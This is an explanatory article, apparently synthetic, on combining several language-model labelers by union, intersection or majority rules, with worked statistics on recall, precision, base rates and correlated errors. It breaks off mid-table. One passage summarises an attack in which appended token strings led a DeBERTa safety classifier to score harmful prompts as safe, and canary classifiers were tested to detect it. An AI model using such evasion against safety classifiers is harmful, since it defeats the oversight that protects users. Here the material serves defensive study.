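# Union versus intersection when combining several language model labelers

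## Labeling with several models and the rules for merging their votes

Developers need labeled examples to train safety classifiers, which sort text into harmful and harmless so that companies can block the harmful text. They also need labels to measure what share of a chatbot's answers are harmful. Large language models now do much of this labeling. Developers commonly have several models label each text, then merge the labels by a fixed rule. The union rule marks a text as harmful if at least one model labels it harmful, while the intersection rule requires every model to do so. Union catches more harmful texts than intersection but also raises more false alarms. The size of these differences depends on how accurate the models are and whether they make mistakes on the same texts.

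An item is whatever receives one label, which can be a user's request, a chatbot's answer, or the two together. A labeler is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to label items. Many papers call it a judge. A flag is a labeler's vote that an item is harmful.

### Why developers use models, and why more than one

Careful human labels are still the standard developers check everything else against, but human labeling is slow and expensive. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that gives 12,000 prompts to each chatbot it tests. The benchmark's makers judged that having people rate every answer would not scale and would be hard to repeat consistently. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) calls human evaluation too slow for use during development.

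Using a panel in place of a single model goes back largely to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time most evaluators relied on GPT-4 alone, although it was costly and tended to favor its own outputs. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three smaller models from three developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). They measured how well each set-up agreed with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On one set of factual questions the panel reached 0.763 and GPT-4 0.627, and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run. Part of the gap came from the prompt, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. On another question set Haiku alone slightly beat the panel. The tasks were question answering and general chat quality, not safety, and Verga and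 colleagues credit Li and colleagues with an earlier multi-judge method from 2023. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, describes the jury of models as a practical alternative that caught on quickly but whose statistics have rarely been studied in depth.

The main reason to use several models for safety labels is that their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 models which of two answers was safer, when the second was a copy of the first with an apology added to the front. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy nearly every time, while Command R clearly favored the original. Combining models with opposite biases can cancel some of the bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant picked one jury of three partly for this purpose, and it was steadier than the other juries they tried, though apologies still swayed it. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues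 (2026) chose their three labelers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the same reason.

### One answer about paracetamol

Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 questions about over-the-counter painkillers, many of them from Reddit. One was about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this because the total stays within the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose is twice the 1,000 mg that the benchmark's rules allow at one time.

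The models in that study answered the questions. Suppose instead that a chatbot has given the approving answer and three labelers must decide whether it is harmful. Labeler A checks the single dose and flags the answer. Labeler B adds up the day's intake, finds 4,000 mg and lets the answer pass. Labeler C does no arithmetic and flags it on the ground that a chatbot should not give dosing advice at all. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers in areas such as regulated professional advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one to mark most of them unsafe, and it gave the same reason as C.

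Another person in the benchmark asked whether it is safe to take 1,000 mg of extra-strength Tylenol, the amount on the label, in a single dose before a hair-removal appointment. If the chatbot says yes, A and B don't flag the answer, but C still does.

Such disagreements are common. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five models labeled answers about drugs and weapons from a widely used safety dataset, and pairs of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the answers.

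A labeler is scored against a reference label, which the scorer takes as true. That label usually comes from people applying a written policy, and policies differ. The 2,000 mg answer is plainly wrong under the dosing rules of Kousar and colleagues. But the annotation guidelines in *AILuminate* tell raters to label medical answers by whether they contain advice and a disclaimer, whether or not the content appears true, so a rater who follows them doesn't judge the dose. Some apparent labeler errors are therefore mismatches between two policies, which no merging rule can fix.

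### Scoring a single labeler

Take 10,000 chatbot answers, 1,000 of them harmful by the reference labels, and suppose that labeler A produces these counts:

| | Harmful (reference) | Harmless (reference) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| A does not flag | 200 | 8,100 | 8,300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are harmful, here 10 percent (1,000 of 10,000). Recall is the share of harmful items that A flags, here 80 percent (800 of 1,000). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that A flags, here 10 percent (900 of 9,000). Precision is the share of the items A flags that are harmful, here 47 percent (800 of 1,700).

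Labeler A's rates look respectable, but more than half of its flags are therefore wrong, because harmless items far outnumber harmful ones. Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the labeler stays the same. If only 100 of the 10,000 answers were harmful, A would flag 80 of those and 990 harmless ones, for a precision of about 7.5 percent. You can't see these problems from accuracy alone. A labels 89 percent of the items in the table correctly, one point less than a program that never flags anything.

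Let B and C have the same recall and false-positive rate as A, though not necessarily the same mistakes.

### From union to intersection

With *n* labelers, write *v* = 1 for a flag and *v* = 0 for its absence, and add up the votes on an item. The k-of-n rule flags the item if

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≥ *k*.

Union is the case *k* = 1 and intersection is the case *k* = *n*. With three labelers, the only rule in between is *k* = 2, the majority. The 2,000 mg answer has two flags, so union and majority flag it but intersection does not. The Tylenol answer has one flag, from C, so only union flags it.

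Any item with at least two flags also has at least one, so raising *k*, the number of flags required, can only remove items from the flagged set. Recall and the false-positive rate therefore fall or stay the same as *k* rises. Precision can rise or fall, depending on which items are removed.

Oesterling and colleagues say that majority voting is the usual way to settle disagreements, but they object that it treats disagreements with different causes alike. In the paracetamol panel, for example, B missed a dosing rule and C applies a stricter policy than the other two, but the two-to-one vote records neither fact.

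Published rules are not always as simple as their names. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses a majority rule, counting a response as unsafe when at least two of three safety models flag it. But one of the three, ShieldGemma, scores the response against four separate policies, and its vote counts as a flag if any of the four scores passes 0.5. That vote is therefore a union of four judgments. Verga and colleagues use "max voting" for right-or-wrong verdicts. They almost certainly mean choosing the verdict with the most votes, because they say they used averages on another task for lack of a clear majority there. Read literally, though, the name describes a union, since the maximum of several zeros and ones is one whenever any of them is one.

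### The same rule under two names

Whether a rule is a union or an intersection depends on which label one counts. If three models label an item and a single "unsafe" vote is enough to mark it unsafe, the item passes as safe only when all three call it safe. The same rule is therefore a union of "unsafe" votes and an intersection of "safe" votes. In general, with *n* labelers, a rule that needs *k* "unsafe" votes to mark an item unsafe needs *n* − *k* + 1 "safe" votes to pass it. When *n* is odd, the majority rule needs the same number of votes for either label, such as two of three.

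Medicine has long compared the same two rules. *Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection*, a study of dairy herds, calls them parallel reading (positive if either test is positive) and serial reading (positive only if both are). *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls them "believe the positive" and "believe the negative". The terms are ambiguous in medicine too, since *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* writes of parallel testing with an AND rule, where "parallel" describes how the tests are run, not how their results are merged.

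In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge whether feedback on students' Python programs was valid. Their "minority veto" marks feedback as invalid if at least a small number of models call it invalid, and the best version set that number at four. If invalid feedback is treated as the equivalent of harmful items, this 4-of-14 rule is about midway between union, which needs one vote, and a simple majority, which needs eight.

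| Wording | Flags needed to mark an item as harmful | Approvals needed to pass it as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject if any objects"; "accept only if all approve"; parallel reading; "believe the positive" | 1 of *n* (union) | *n* of *n* |
| "Minority veto" of Jain and colleagues | 4 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Majority of three | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| "Reject only if all object"; "accept if any approves"; serial reading; "believe the negative" | *n* of *n* (intersection) | 1 of *n* |
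| Any k-of-n rule | *k* of *n* | *n* − *k* + 1 of *n* |

The translation assumes that every labeler returns one of the two labels, but in practice some return nothing usable. Suppose A and B approve an item and C's output is garbled. "Reject if any objects" accepts the item because nobody objected, while "accept only if all approve" rejects it because only two approved. In the data of Jain and colleagues, 9.7 percent of the verdicts were missing at first. This hardly affected the minority veto, but a rule that required 10 approvals did worse because it treated each missing verdict as a vote against. They call the two rules conceptually equivalent. The rules are of the same kind, but their thresholds are off by one, since requiring 10 approvals exactly matches a veto by five.

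The direction can also flip within a study. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) scores chatbots on harmful prompts, where the good outcome is a safe response, and on innocent prompts, where the good outcome is a helpful one. A rule that awarded the good outcome whenever any one judge did would take the intersection of "unsafe" votes on the harmful prompts and the intersection of "refused" votes on the innocent ones, which would make the chatbot look better on both. The paper reports its main results by a majority vote of three judges, which avoids the problem.

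### Three uses of a label

Which errors are acceptable depends on what the labels are for. Someone training a classifier needs correct labels more than a label for every item, so they can discard doubtful items or keep them as a separate class. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the second approach. A strict model and a loose one labeled the training data for the Qwen3Guard classifier, and items on which they conflicted were labeled "controversial".

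Anyone reporting a harm rate has to keep the doubtful items, since those may well be harmful more or less often than the rest. But misses and false alarms that cancel out do not distort the rate. Labeler A flags 17 percent of the answers when 10 percent are harmful. A labeler with 200 misses and only 200 false alarms would report exactly 10 percent, despite 400 wrong labels. *AILuminate* instead tuned its panel to let few harmful answers pass, and acknowledges that the panel therefore probably reports too many as unsafe. Most of its grades compare a chatbot with reference systems scored by the same panel, which removes much of the bias. The top grade, however, requires that the panel find at most 0.1 percent of answers in violation, so a panel with a false-positive rate above that would deny the grade to a chatbot that never gave a violating answer.

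The third use is to decide which items a person should read. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while missing a harmful item is the more serious mistake. Many developers do not merge the votes into one label for this use. Mo and colleagues accepted a label when all three of their models agreed on the verdict and the type of harm, which settled 20,133 items, and sent the other 12,327 to human annotators. Their rule differs from intersection, which would have labeled every item with a split verdict harmless.

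The same votes can be used both to select training data and to decide which items humans label. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), an accounting benchmark, three models labeled 20,000 pairs. The 11,161 pairs on which all three agreed became training data, and the other 8,839 went to human annotators. No person read any of the 11,161, so any mistake all three models shared went into the training set.

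## What each rule does to recall and precision

Some effects of a merging rule follow from its definition alone, but the size of those effects depends on the labelers' accuracy and on how common harmful items are.

### What holds for any panel

Union flags every item that labeler A flags, plus whatever B and C add. It therefore catches every harmful item that A catches and repeats every false alarm that A raises, and the same holds for B and C. Write *r*ᵢ for the recall of labeler *i* and *f*ᵢ for its false-positive rate. Then

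union recall ≥ the largest *r*ᵢ, and union false-positive rate ≥ the largest *f*ᵢ.

Intersection flags only items that A, B and C all flag, so the inequalities turn round:

intersection recall ≤ the smallest *r*ᵢ, and intersection false-positive rate ≤ the smallest *f*ᵢ.

A union flags every item that any of its members flags, so its recall is at least that of its best member and its false-positive rate is at least that of its worst. If labeler C flags 30 percent of harmless items, the union of A, B and C flags at least 30 percent of them, however accurate A and B are. An intersection's recall is at most that of its worst member, so including a labeler that rarely flags anything keeps recall low.

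Majority vote falls between union and intersection on both rates, but it can do better or worse than every individual labeler. Suppose A, B and C each miss 20 of 100 harmful items. If exactly two labelers miss each of 30 items, majority vote misses all 30, so its recall is 70 percent while each labeler's is 80 percent. If no two labelers miss the same item, majority vote misses none.

None of the rules guarantees better precision, and requiring more votes can lower it. For example, labelers A and B might judge 20 harmful and 80 harmless answers about painkillers. Ten of the harmless answers mention a dangerous dose in order to warn against it, and both labelers flag all ten. Each also flags ten harmful answers, but they agree on only two of those. Requiring both votes therefore gives a precision of 17% (2 of 12 flagged answers are harmful), compared with 64% (18 of 28) when either vote is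 enough.

| | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Intersection | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Union | 18 | 10 | 64% |

With two labelers, A and B, intersection has higher precision than A alone only if B confirms a larger share of A's correct flags than of A's false alarms. Here B confirms two of A's ten correct flags and all ten of its false alarms, so intersection has lower precision than A. Across both labelers, intersection discards sixteen correct flags and no false alarms.

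### Three labelers with independent errors

Calculating each rule's recall and precision requires an assumption about how much the labelers' mistakes overlap. The usual assumption is that mistakes are independent within each class. Among harmful items, A missing an item doesn't change the chance that B misses it, and the same holds for false alarms among harmless items. The votes are still correlated across all items, because any decent labeler flags harmful items more often than harmless ones.

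Under independence the rates multiply:

- Union recall = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ), which is one minus the product of the miss rates.
- Union false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₙ).
- Intersection recall = *r*₁*r*₂…*r*ₙ, and intersection false-positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂…*f*ₙ.

If all *n* labelers have the same recall *r*, the chance that exactly *j* of them flag a harmful item is C(*n*, *j*) *r*ʲ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* labelers out of *n*. Summing this from *j* = *k* to *n* gives the recall of the k-of-n rule, and replacing *r* with the labelers' false-positive rate *f* gives the rule's false-positive rate. Al Hammadi, Alhussein and colleagues (2015) use the same sums in *Unified Analysis of Cooperative Spectrum Sensing over Composite and Generalized Fading Channels* for radio receivers that vote on whether a licensed transmitter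 is occupying a channel. Radio engineers in this field have studied k-of-n rules closely because a miss causes interference and a false alarm leaves a channel idle.

In an example where harm is rarer, the base rate is 2 percent, so 200 of 10,000 answers are harmful and 9,800 are harmless. A, B and C each have a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, half the earlier rate.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
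|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One labeler | 0.80 | 0.05 | 160 | 490 | 0.25 |
| Union | 0.992 | 0.143 | 198 | 1,398 | 0.12 |
| Majority | 0.896 | 0.007 | 179 | 71 | 0.72 |
| Intersection | 0.512 | 0.0001 | 102 | 1 | 0.99 |

Union finds 38 more harmful answers than a single labeler but raises about 900 more false alarms. Intersection raises almost no false alarms but misses nearly half of the harmful answers. Majority vote finds more harmful answers than the single labeler and raises fewer false alarms. This is always the case when three labelers make independent errors and have the same recall, above one half, and the same false-positive rate, below one half.

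Real panels always satisfy the set inequalities, but their rates can differ greatly from those obtained by multiplying the individual models' rates. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three cheap models grade 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems. Human experts had passed 34 percent of the solutions. The positive label is "pass", so intersection passes a proof only if all three models do.

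| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.812 | 0.815 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.889 | 0.716 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.953 | 0.640 |
| Majority | 0.912 | 0.744 |
| Intersection | 0.777 | 0.855 |

Moving from majority to intersection raised precision by 11 points and lowered recall by 13.5. Intersection also had higher precision than majority on the 600 proofs that Grayzel had not used while exploring the data, 0.861 to 0.776. Majority has lower recall than Gemma alone and lower precision than DeepSeek alone. These figures imply that the three models wrongly pass about 10, 18 and 28 percent of bad proofs. If their errors were independent, intersection would wrongly pass 0.5 percent. It passed about 7 percent, because the models tend to wrongly pass the same proofs.

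### Limits without independence

The labelers' individual recall and false-positive rates limit those of the combination, even when nobody knows how the errors overlap. For two labelers, the union's false positives are A's plus B's minus the ones they share, which would otherwise be counted twice. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) builds its model of combined mammography readings on this subtraction. If one labeler shares all its false positives with the other, the union has only as many as the worse labeler alone. If they share none, the rates add up. For any number of labelers, the union's false-positive rate therefore lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of the rates. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the corresponding limits for recall and for intersection, which are the tightest possible when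 only the individual rates are known.

For majority, that paper uses only the fact that the rule lies between intersection and union. Counting misses gives narrower limits. A harmful item escapes a majority of three only if at least two labelers miss it, so the majority's miss rate is at most half the sum of the three miss rates. By the same count, its false-positive rate is at most half the sum of theirs. With the rates of the running example, the limits are:

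| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Union | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.29 |
| Majority | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0 to 0.075 | 0.16 to 1.00 |
| Intersection | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.14 to 1.00 |

These ranges are too wide to use for choosing a rule. An intersection of three labelers that each have a precision of 0.25 could have nearly perfect precision, or lower precision than any of them. Knowing each labeler's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the panel's accuracy.

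### The same rules at a 30 percent base rate

If harmful answers become more common but don't otherwise change, precision rises while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. If errors are again independent and 3,000 of 10,000 answers are harmful, precision is 0.87 for one labeler, 0.75 for union, 0.98 for majority and above 0.999 for intersection.

The order is the same as at 2 percent, and it would be the same at any base rate, because precision rises with the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. That ratio is 7 for union, 16 for one labeler, 124 for majority and 4,096 for intersection. The order by total errors is another matter:

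| Rule | Misses at 2% | False alarms at 2% | All errors at 2% | Misses at 30% | False alarms at 30% | All errors at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One labeler | 40 | 490 | 530 | 600 | 350 | 950 |
| Union | 2 | 1,398 | 1,399 | 24 | 998 | 1,022 |
| Majority | 21 | 71 | 92 | 312 | 51 | 363 |
| Intersection | 98 | 1 | 99 | 1,464 | 1 | 1,465 |

Intersection makes almost as few errors as majority vote when harm is rare, but more errors than any other rule when harm is common. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains this pattern for two medical tests. When a disease is rare, most errors are false positives, which intersection reduces. When it is common, most errors are misses, which union reduces.

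Test sets often have a different base rate from the traffic a labeler will later see. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) collected records of coding agents, some of which go beyond their assigned task in harmful ways. Half of the training records show this behavior, but the researchers set the share in the main test set at 8.1 percent to be closer to real use. A union with the running example's rates would have a precision of 0.87 on the half-and-half records, 0.38 at 8.1 percent and 0.12 at 2 percent. A developer who measures precision on a balanced test set could easily conclude that union's false alarms are a minor problem.

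### Choosing k from the cost of each error

Counting all errors together treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. Let a miss cost *c*ₘ and a false alarm *c*_f, and write π for the base rate. Consider all the items that have exactly *j* flags. Leaving them unflagged incurs the cost of a miss for each harmful one among them, while flagging them incurs the cost of a false alarm for each harmless one. Flagging is cheaper if

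π · *c*ₘ · *r*ʲ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ʲ > (1 − π) · *c*_f · *f*ʲ(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

The factor C(*n*, *j*) appears on both sides and cancels. If *r* is larger than *f*, each additional flag multiplies the left side by more than the right, so once the inequality holds for some number of flags, it holds for every larger number. The best *k* is the smallest *j* that satisfies it. Al Hammadi and colleagues arrive at the same comparison, except that the base rate has to go into the cost weights.

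The running example at a 2 percent base rate splits up like this:

| Flags on the item | Harmful items | Harmless items | Harmless per harmful |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8,402 | 5,251 |
| 1 | 19 | 1,327 | 69 |
| 2 | 77 | 70 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 102 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

Union differs from majority only in also flagging items that only one labeler flagged, so it is better only if a miss is more than 69 times as bad as a false alarm. Intersection is better than majority only if a false alarm is at least about 10 percent worse than a miss. Majority is best for anything in between. At a 30 percent base rate, union is better than majority only if a miss is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and intersection is better only if a false alarm is more than 23 times as bad as a miss.

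An item with one flag out of three has a 1.4 percent chance of being harmful, which is below the 2 percent base rate, because the two labelers that didn't flag it are stronger evidence against harm than the one flag is for it. With two labelers, union becomes the best rule when a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio rises to 69 for three labelers, 328 for four and 1,559 for five. *Attack Prevention for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2011) reports the same tendency for radio receivers. As more receivers vote, the penalty for a miss has to be higher before union is the best k-of-n rule. A developer who adds labelers to a union is therefore assuming either that a miss is far worse than a false alarm or that the labelers' errors are far from independent.

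Few people can say offhand how many false alarms a miss is worth. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a medical paper, gets at the ratio by asking at what risk someone would act. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 percent, but not if it were lower, implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. If *t* is this threshold risk, a rule's net benefit is

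(true positives / all items) − (false positives / all items) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The best rule can change with the base rate even when a team's preferences stay the same. Suppose a safety team wants a person to read any answer with at least a 20 percent chance of being harmful. At a 2 percent base rate, majority has a net benefit of 0.016 and union has −0.015, which is worse than flagging nothing. At a 30 percent base rate, union is slightly better, at 0.273 to majority's 0.268.

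Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, carry out this kind of calculation with real medical tests and include the cost and discomfort of testing. For prostate cancer they consider two blood tests and an ultrasound examination, and assume independent errors. When treating a sick patient brings about 2.85 times the benefit that treating a healthy one does harm, the best choice changes with the patient's risk:

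- between 12 and 27 percent, the intersection of the two blood tests;
- between 27 and 44 percent, the more sensitive blood test alone;
- between 44 and 63 percent, the union of the two blood tests.

Below that range, no test is worthwhile, and above it doctors should treat without testing. The majority rule, which needs the ultrasound as a tiebreaker, is hardly ever worthwhile for prostate cancer. For colorectal cancer, where the tests are more accurate, Böttcher and Felder find a large region in which the majority rule is best.

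A developer can save money by querying the models one at a time and stopping once the label is settled. Union can stop at the first flag, intersection at the first approval, and majority once two models agree. In the running example at a 2 percent base rate, intersection takes an average of 1.1 queries per item, majority 2.1 and union 2.8. The final labels are the same as with three queries each time, but the developer doesn't learn how the remaining models would have voted.

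Some formulas for *k* leave out both costs and base rate. *An Efficient Technique for Protecting Location Privacy of Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Users* (2018) uses one that minimizes the miss rate plus the false-positive rate:

*k* = min(*n*, ⌈*n* / (1 + α)⌉), where α = ln(*f* / *r*) / ln((1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)),

and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the running example *n* / (1 + α) is 1.08, so *k* is 2. The result is close to the edge, and with a false-positive rate of 3 percent instead of 5 the formula would pick union. Minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) scores panels by J, in a test where language models accepted or rejected 492 queries and a panel accepted one only if all its members did. Panels of two or three did slightly better than single models, and it mattered which models sat together.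 But J gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a point of false-positive rate. At a 2 percent base rate, a point of recall is 2 answers in 10,000 and a point of false-positive rate is 98.

These rules all count flags and ignore which labelers raised them. For identical labelers with independent errors, the count contains all the information in the votes, and *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) notes that a k-of-n rule is then optimal. When labelers differ, counting alone can discard a good deal of information. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* examines three COVID-19 antigen tests, one of which had a measured false-positive rate of zero. A rule that accepts a positive result from that test alone, and otherwise requires both of the others to be positive, has a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of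 84.6 percent, compared with 79 percent for a simple majority at the same false-positive rate.

### Comparing rules at the same false-positive rate

Union has higher recall than a single labeler, but loosening the single labeler's threshold also raises recall. Many labelers return a score rather than a yes or no, and a developer can flag more items by lowering the score required for a flag. Comparing a union that has a 14.3 percent false-positive rate with one labeler at 5 percent therefore mixes the benefit of extra labelers with the benefit of flagging more items.

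Part of union's gain in recall comes from flagging more items, which a single labeler can also do with a lower threshold. Suppose labeler A's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless items and one for harmful ones, spaced so that A has a recall of 0.80 at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If we lower A's threshold until it flags 14.3 percent of harmless items, as union does, its recall rises to 0.92, compared with 0.992 for union. A alone could therefore have provided 12 of the 19 points of recall that union gained over the original A.

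The fairer test is to give every rule the same allowance of false alarms and reset the labelers' thresholds to fit. With the same bell curves, independent errors and an overall false-positive rate of 5 percent, the results are:

| Rule | False-positive rate of each labeler | Recall of the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| One labeler | 5% | 0.80 |
| Union | 1.7% | 0.95 |
| Majority | 13.5% | 0.98 |
| Intersection | 36.8% | 0.95 |

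Neither union nor intersection has an advantage in recall once the labelers' thresholds suit the rule, which means strict labelers for union and lenient ones for intersection. Much of union's reputation for high recall, and intersection's for high precision, comes from using the two rules without adjusting the thresholds.

The ranking depends on the shape of the score curves. Al Hammadi and colleagues simulated ten radio receivers and varied the detection threshold. In one type of channel, the lowest weighted error rate was about 1 in 100 for both union and intersection, but about 1 in 8,000 for the best rule, which required three of the ten votes. *Cooperative spectrum sensing over unreliable reporting channel* (2011) reports that union often does best when every vote arrives intact. When some votes are garbled, the best rule depends on the target miss rate. Garbled votes also set a minimum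 false alarm rate for union. For example, if a program misreads 1 percent of the labelers' answers as flags, a union of three will have a false alarm rate of at least about 3 percent, however strict the labelers are.

Labelers that return only yes or no have no threshold to adjust, but a developer can still match a given false-positive rate by flagging some items at random. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (2017) studies the rule that maximizes detection under a cap on false alarms, where the rule may flag only a random share of the items with a given vote count. In the running example, a panel with a cap of 5 percent would flag every item with two or three flags and a random 32 percent of those with one. Its recall would be 0.93, compared with 0.80 for a single labeler at the same cap. Few developers would want to flag answers at random, but the difference in recall shows how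 much the extra labelers contribute when their errors are independent.

Published comparisons do not always make this adjustment. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, attacked a safety classifier built on the language model DeBERTa. An automated search added strings of tokens to 100 prompts, and the classifier then scored 49 of them as safe. Leong then tested whether other classifiers, called canaries, could expose the attack. A canary flags a prompt when its score differs from DeBERTa's by more than it does on 95 percent of clean inputs, so each canary has a false-positive rate of about 5 percent.

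The best single canary caught 46 of the 49 prompts. The best pair caught 48 when any one alarm was enough to flag a prompt, and adding a third canary did not raise that number. Each canary's threshold allowed a 5 percent false-positive rate, and Leong acknowledges leaving the thresholds unchanged as the panel grew. The combined rate could therefore range from 5 to 10 percent with two canaries and from 5 to 15 percent with three, or be 14.3 percent with three if the false alarms are independent. Dividing the 5 percent among the canaries would have kept the combined rate at or below 5 percent, but might have caught fewer prompts.

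Two more catches in 49 is also a small difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the pair runs from 89.3 to 99.6 percent, which includes the best single canary's 93.9 percent. That canary might have caught the same two prompts with a slightly looser threshold. The third canary caught nothing that the pair had missed, so it could only add false alarms.

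## How shared mistakes change the calculation

Grayzel's three proof graders passed the same bad proofs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This much overlap changes the recall and precision of every merging rule.

### Independent errors and plain agreement

The running example has so far assumed errors that are independent given the true label, that is, within each class. Writing *y* for the true label, the assumption is

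P(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ | *y*) = P(*v*₁ | *y*) · P(*v*₂ | *y*) · … · P(*v*ₙ | *y*).

Statisticians call this conditional independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that majority voting and most classical ways of weighting votes assume it. They expect language models to violate it because the models share training data, architectures, prompts and ways of failing. In the paracetamol panel, B missed the 2,000 mg dose because it checked only the day's total. If A had done the same, both would have missed that answer and probably the next one like it.

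A high rate of agreement is not evidence of shared mistakes. Two labelers that are each right 90 percent of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81 percent of items and both wrong on 1 percent, so with yes-or-no labels they agree on 82 percent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore start from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce,

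expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two accuracies. They subtract it from the observed agreement and divide by the most that could remain, which is one minus the expected agreement. The result is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Geirhos and colleagues devised this measure to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel and colleagues extended it to models that give probabilities or choose among several answers.

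In the running example, with a 2 percent base rate, A and B agree on 90 percent of answers if their errors are independent and on 94 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.4 in each class. A developer could easily overlook that difference, even though false alarms shared by all three labelers are a hundred times as common in the second case.

### The joint error rate of two labelers

For items of one class, such as the harmless ones, let *E*₁ be 1 when the first labeler is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let *E*₂ be the same for the second labeler. Their averages are the error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both labelers are wrong, so its average is the joint error rate *J*.

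The covariance of the two errors is *J* − *p*₁*p*₂. The standard deviation of a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, and solving for *J* gives

*J* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Independent errors would produce an overlap of *p*₁*p*₂, and correlation accounts for the rest of the overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that judge the same claims, where the danger is that both accept a false one.

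The error rates alone also limit *J*. Two labelers cannot share more errors than the better one makes, and if their error rates add up to more than 1, some errors have to coincide:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂).

The Fréchet bounds limit how often two labelers can both be wrong, given their individual error rates. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, one labeler errs 10 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. The joint error rate is 0.5 percent if the errors are independent and can be as high as 5 percent. Even at 5 percent, the correlation is only 0.69, because the weaker labeler makes errors that the better one does not. A correlation that looks moderate can therefore be close to the highest possible. Gorbett and colleagues also report each correlation as a share of its maximum.

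For two labelers from the running example and a correlation of 0.4:

- Both miss a harmful answer with probability 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.104, compared with 0.04 under independence.
- Both flag a harmless answer with probability 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0215, compared with 0.0025.

The same correlation multiplies joint misses by 2.6 and joint false alarms by 8.6. For accurate labelers, almost all joint errors come from correlation. Gorbett and colleagues remark that the correlation term is often small next to the product, but that is true only of labelers that err a lot. When both labelers have the error rate *p*, the correlation term is larger than the product if their correlation ρ exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*). This threshold is 0.25 at an error rate of 20 percent and about 0.05 at 5 percent.

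### Joint misses hurt union, joint false alarms hurt intersection

For two labelers with recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂ and false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the rates of both rules follow from the joint errors:

| | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
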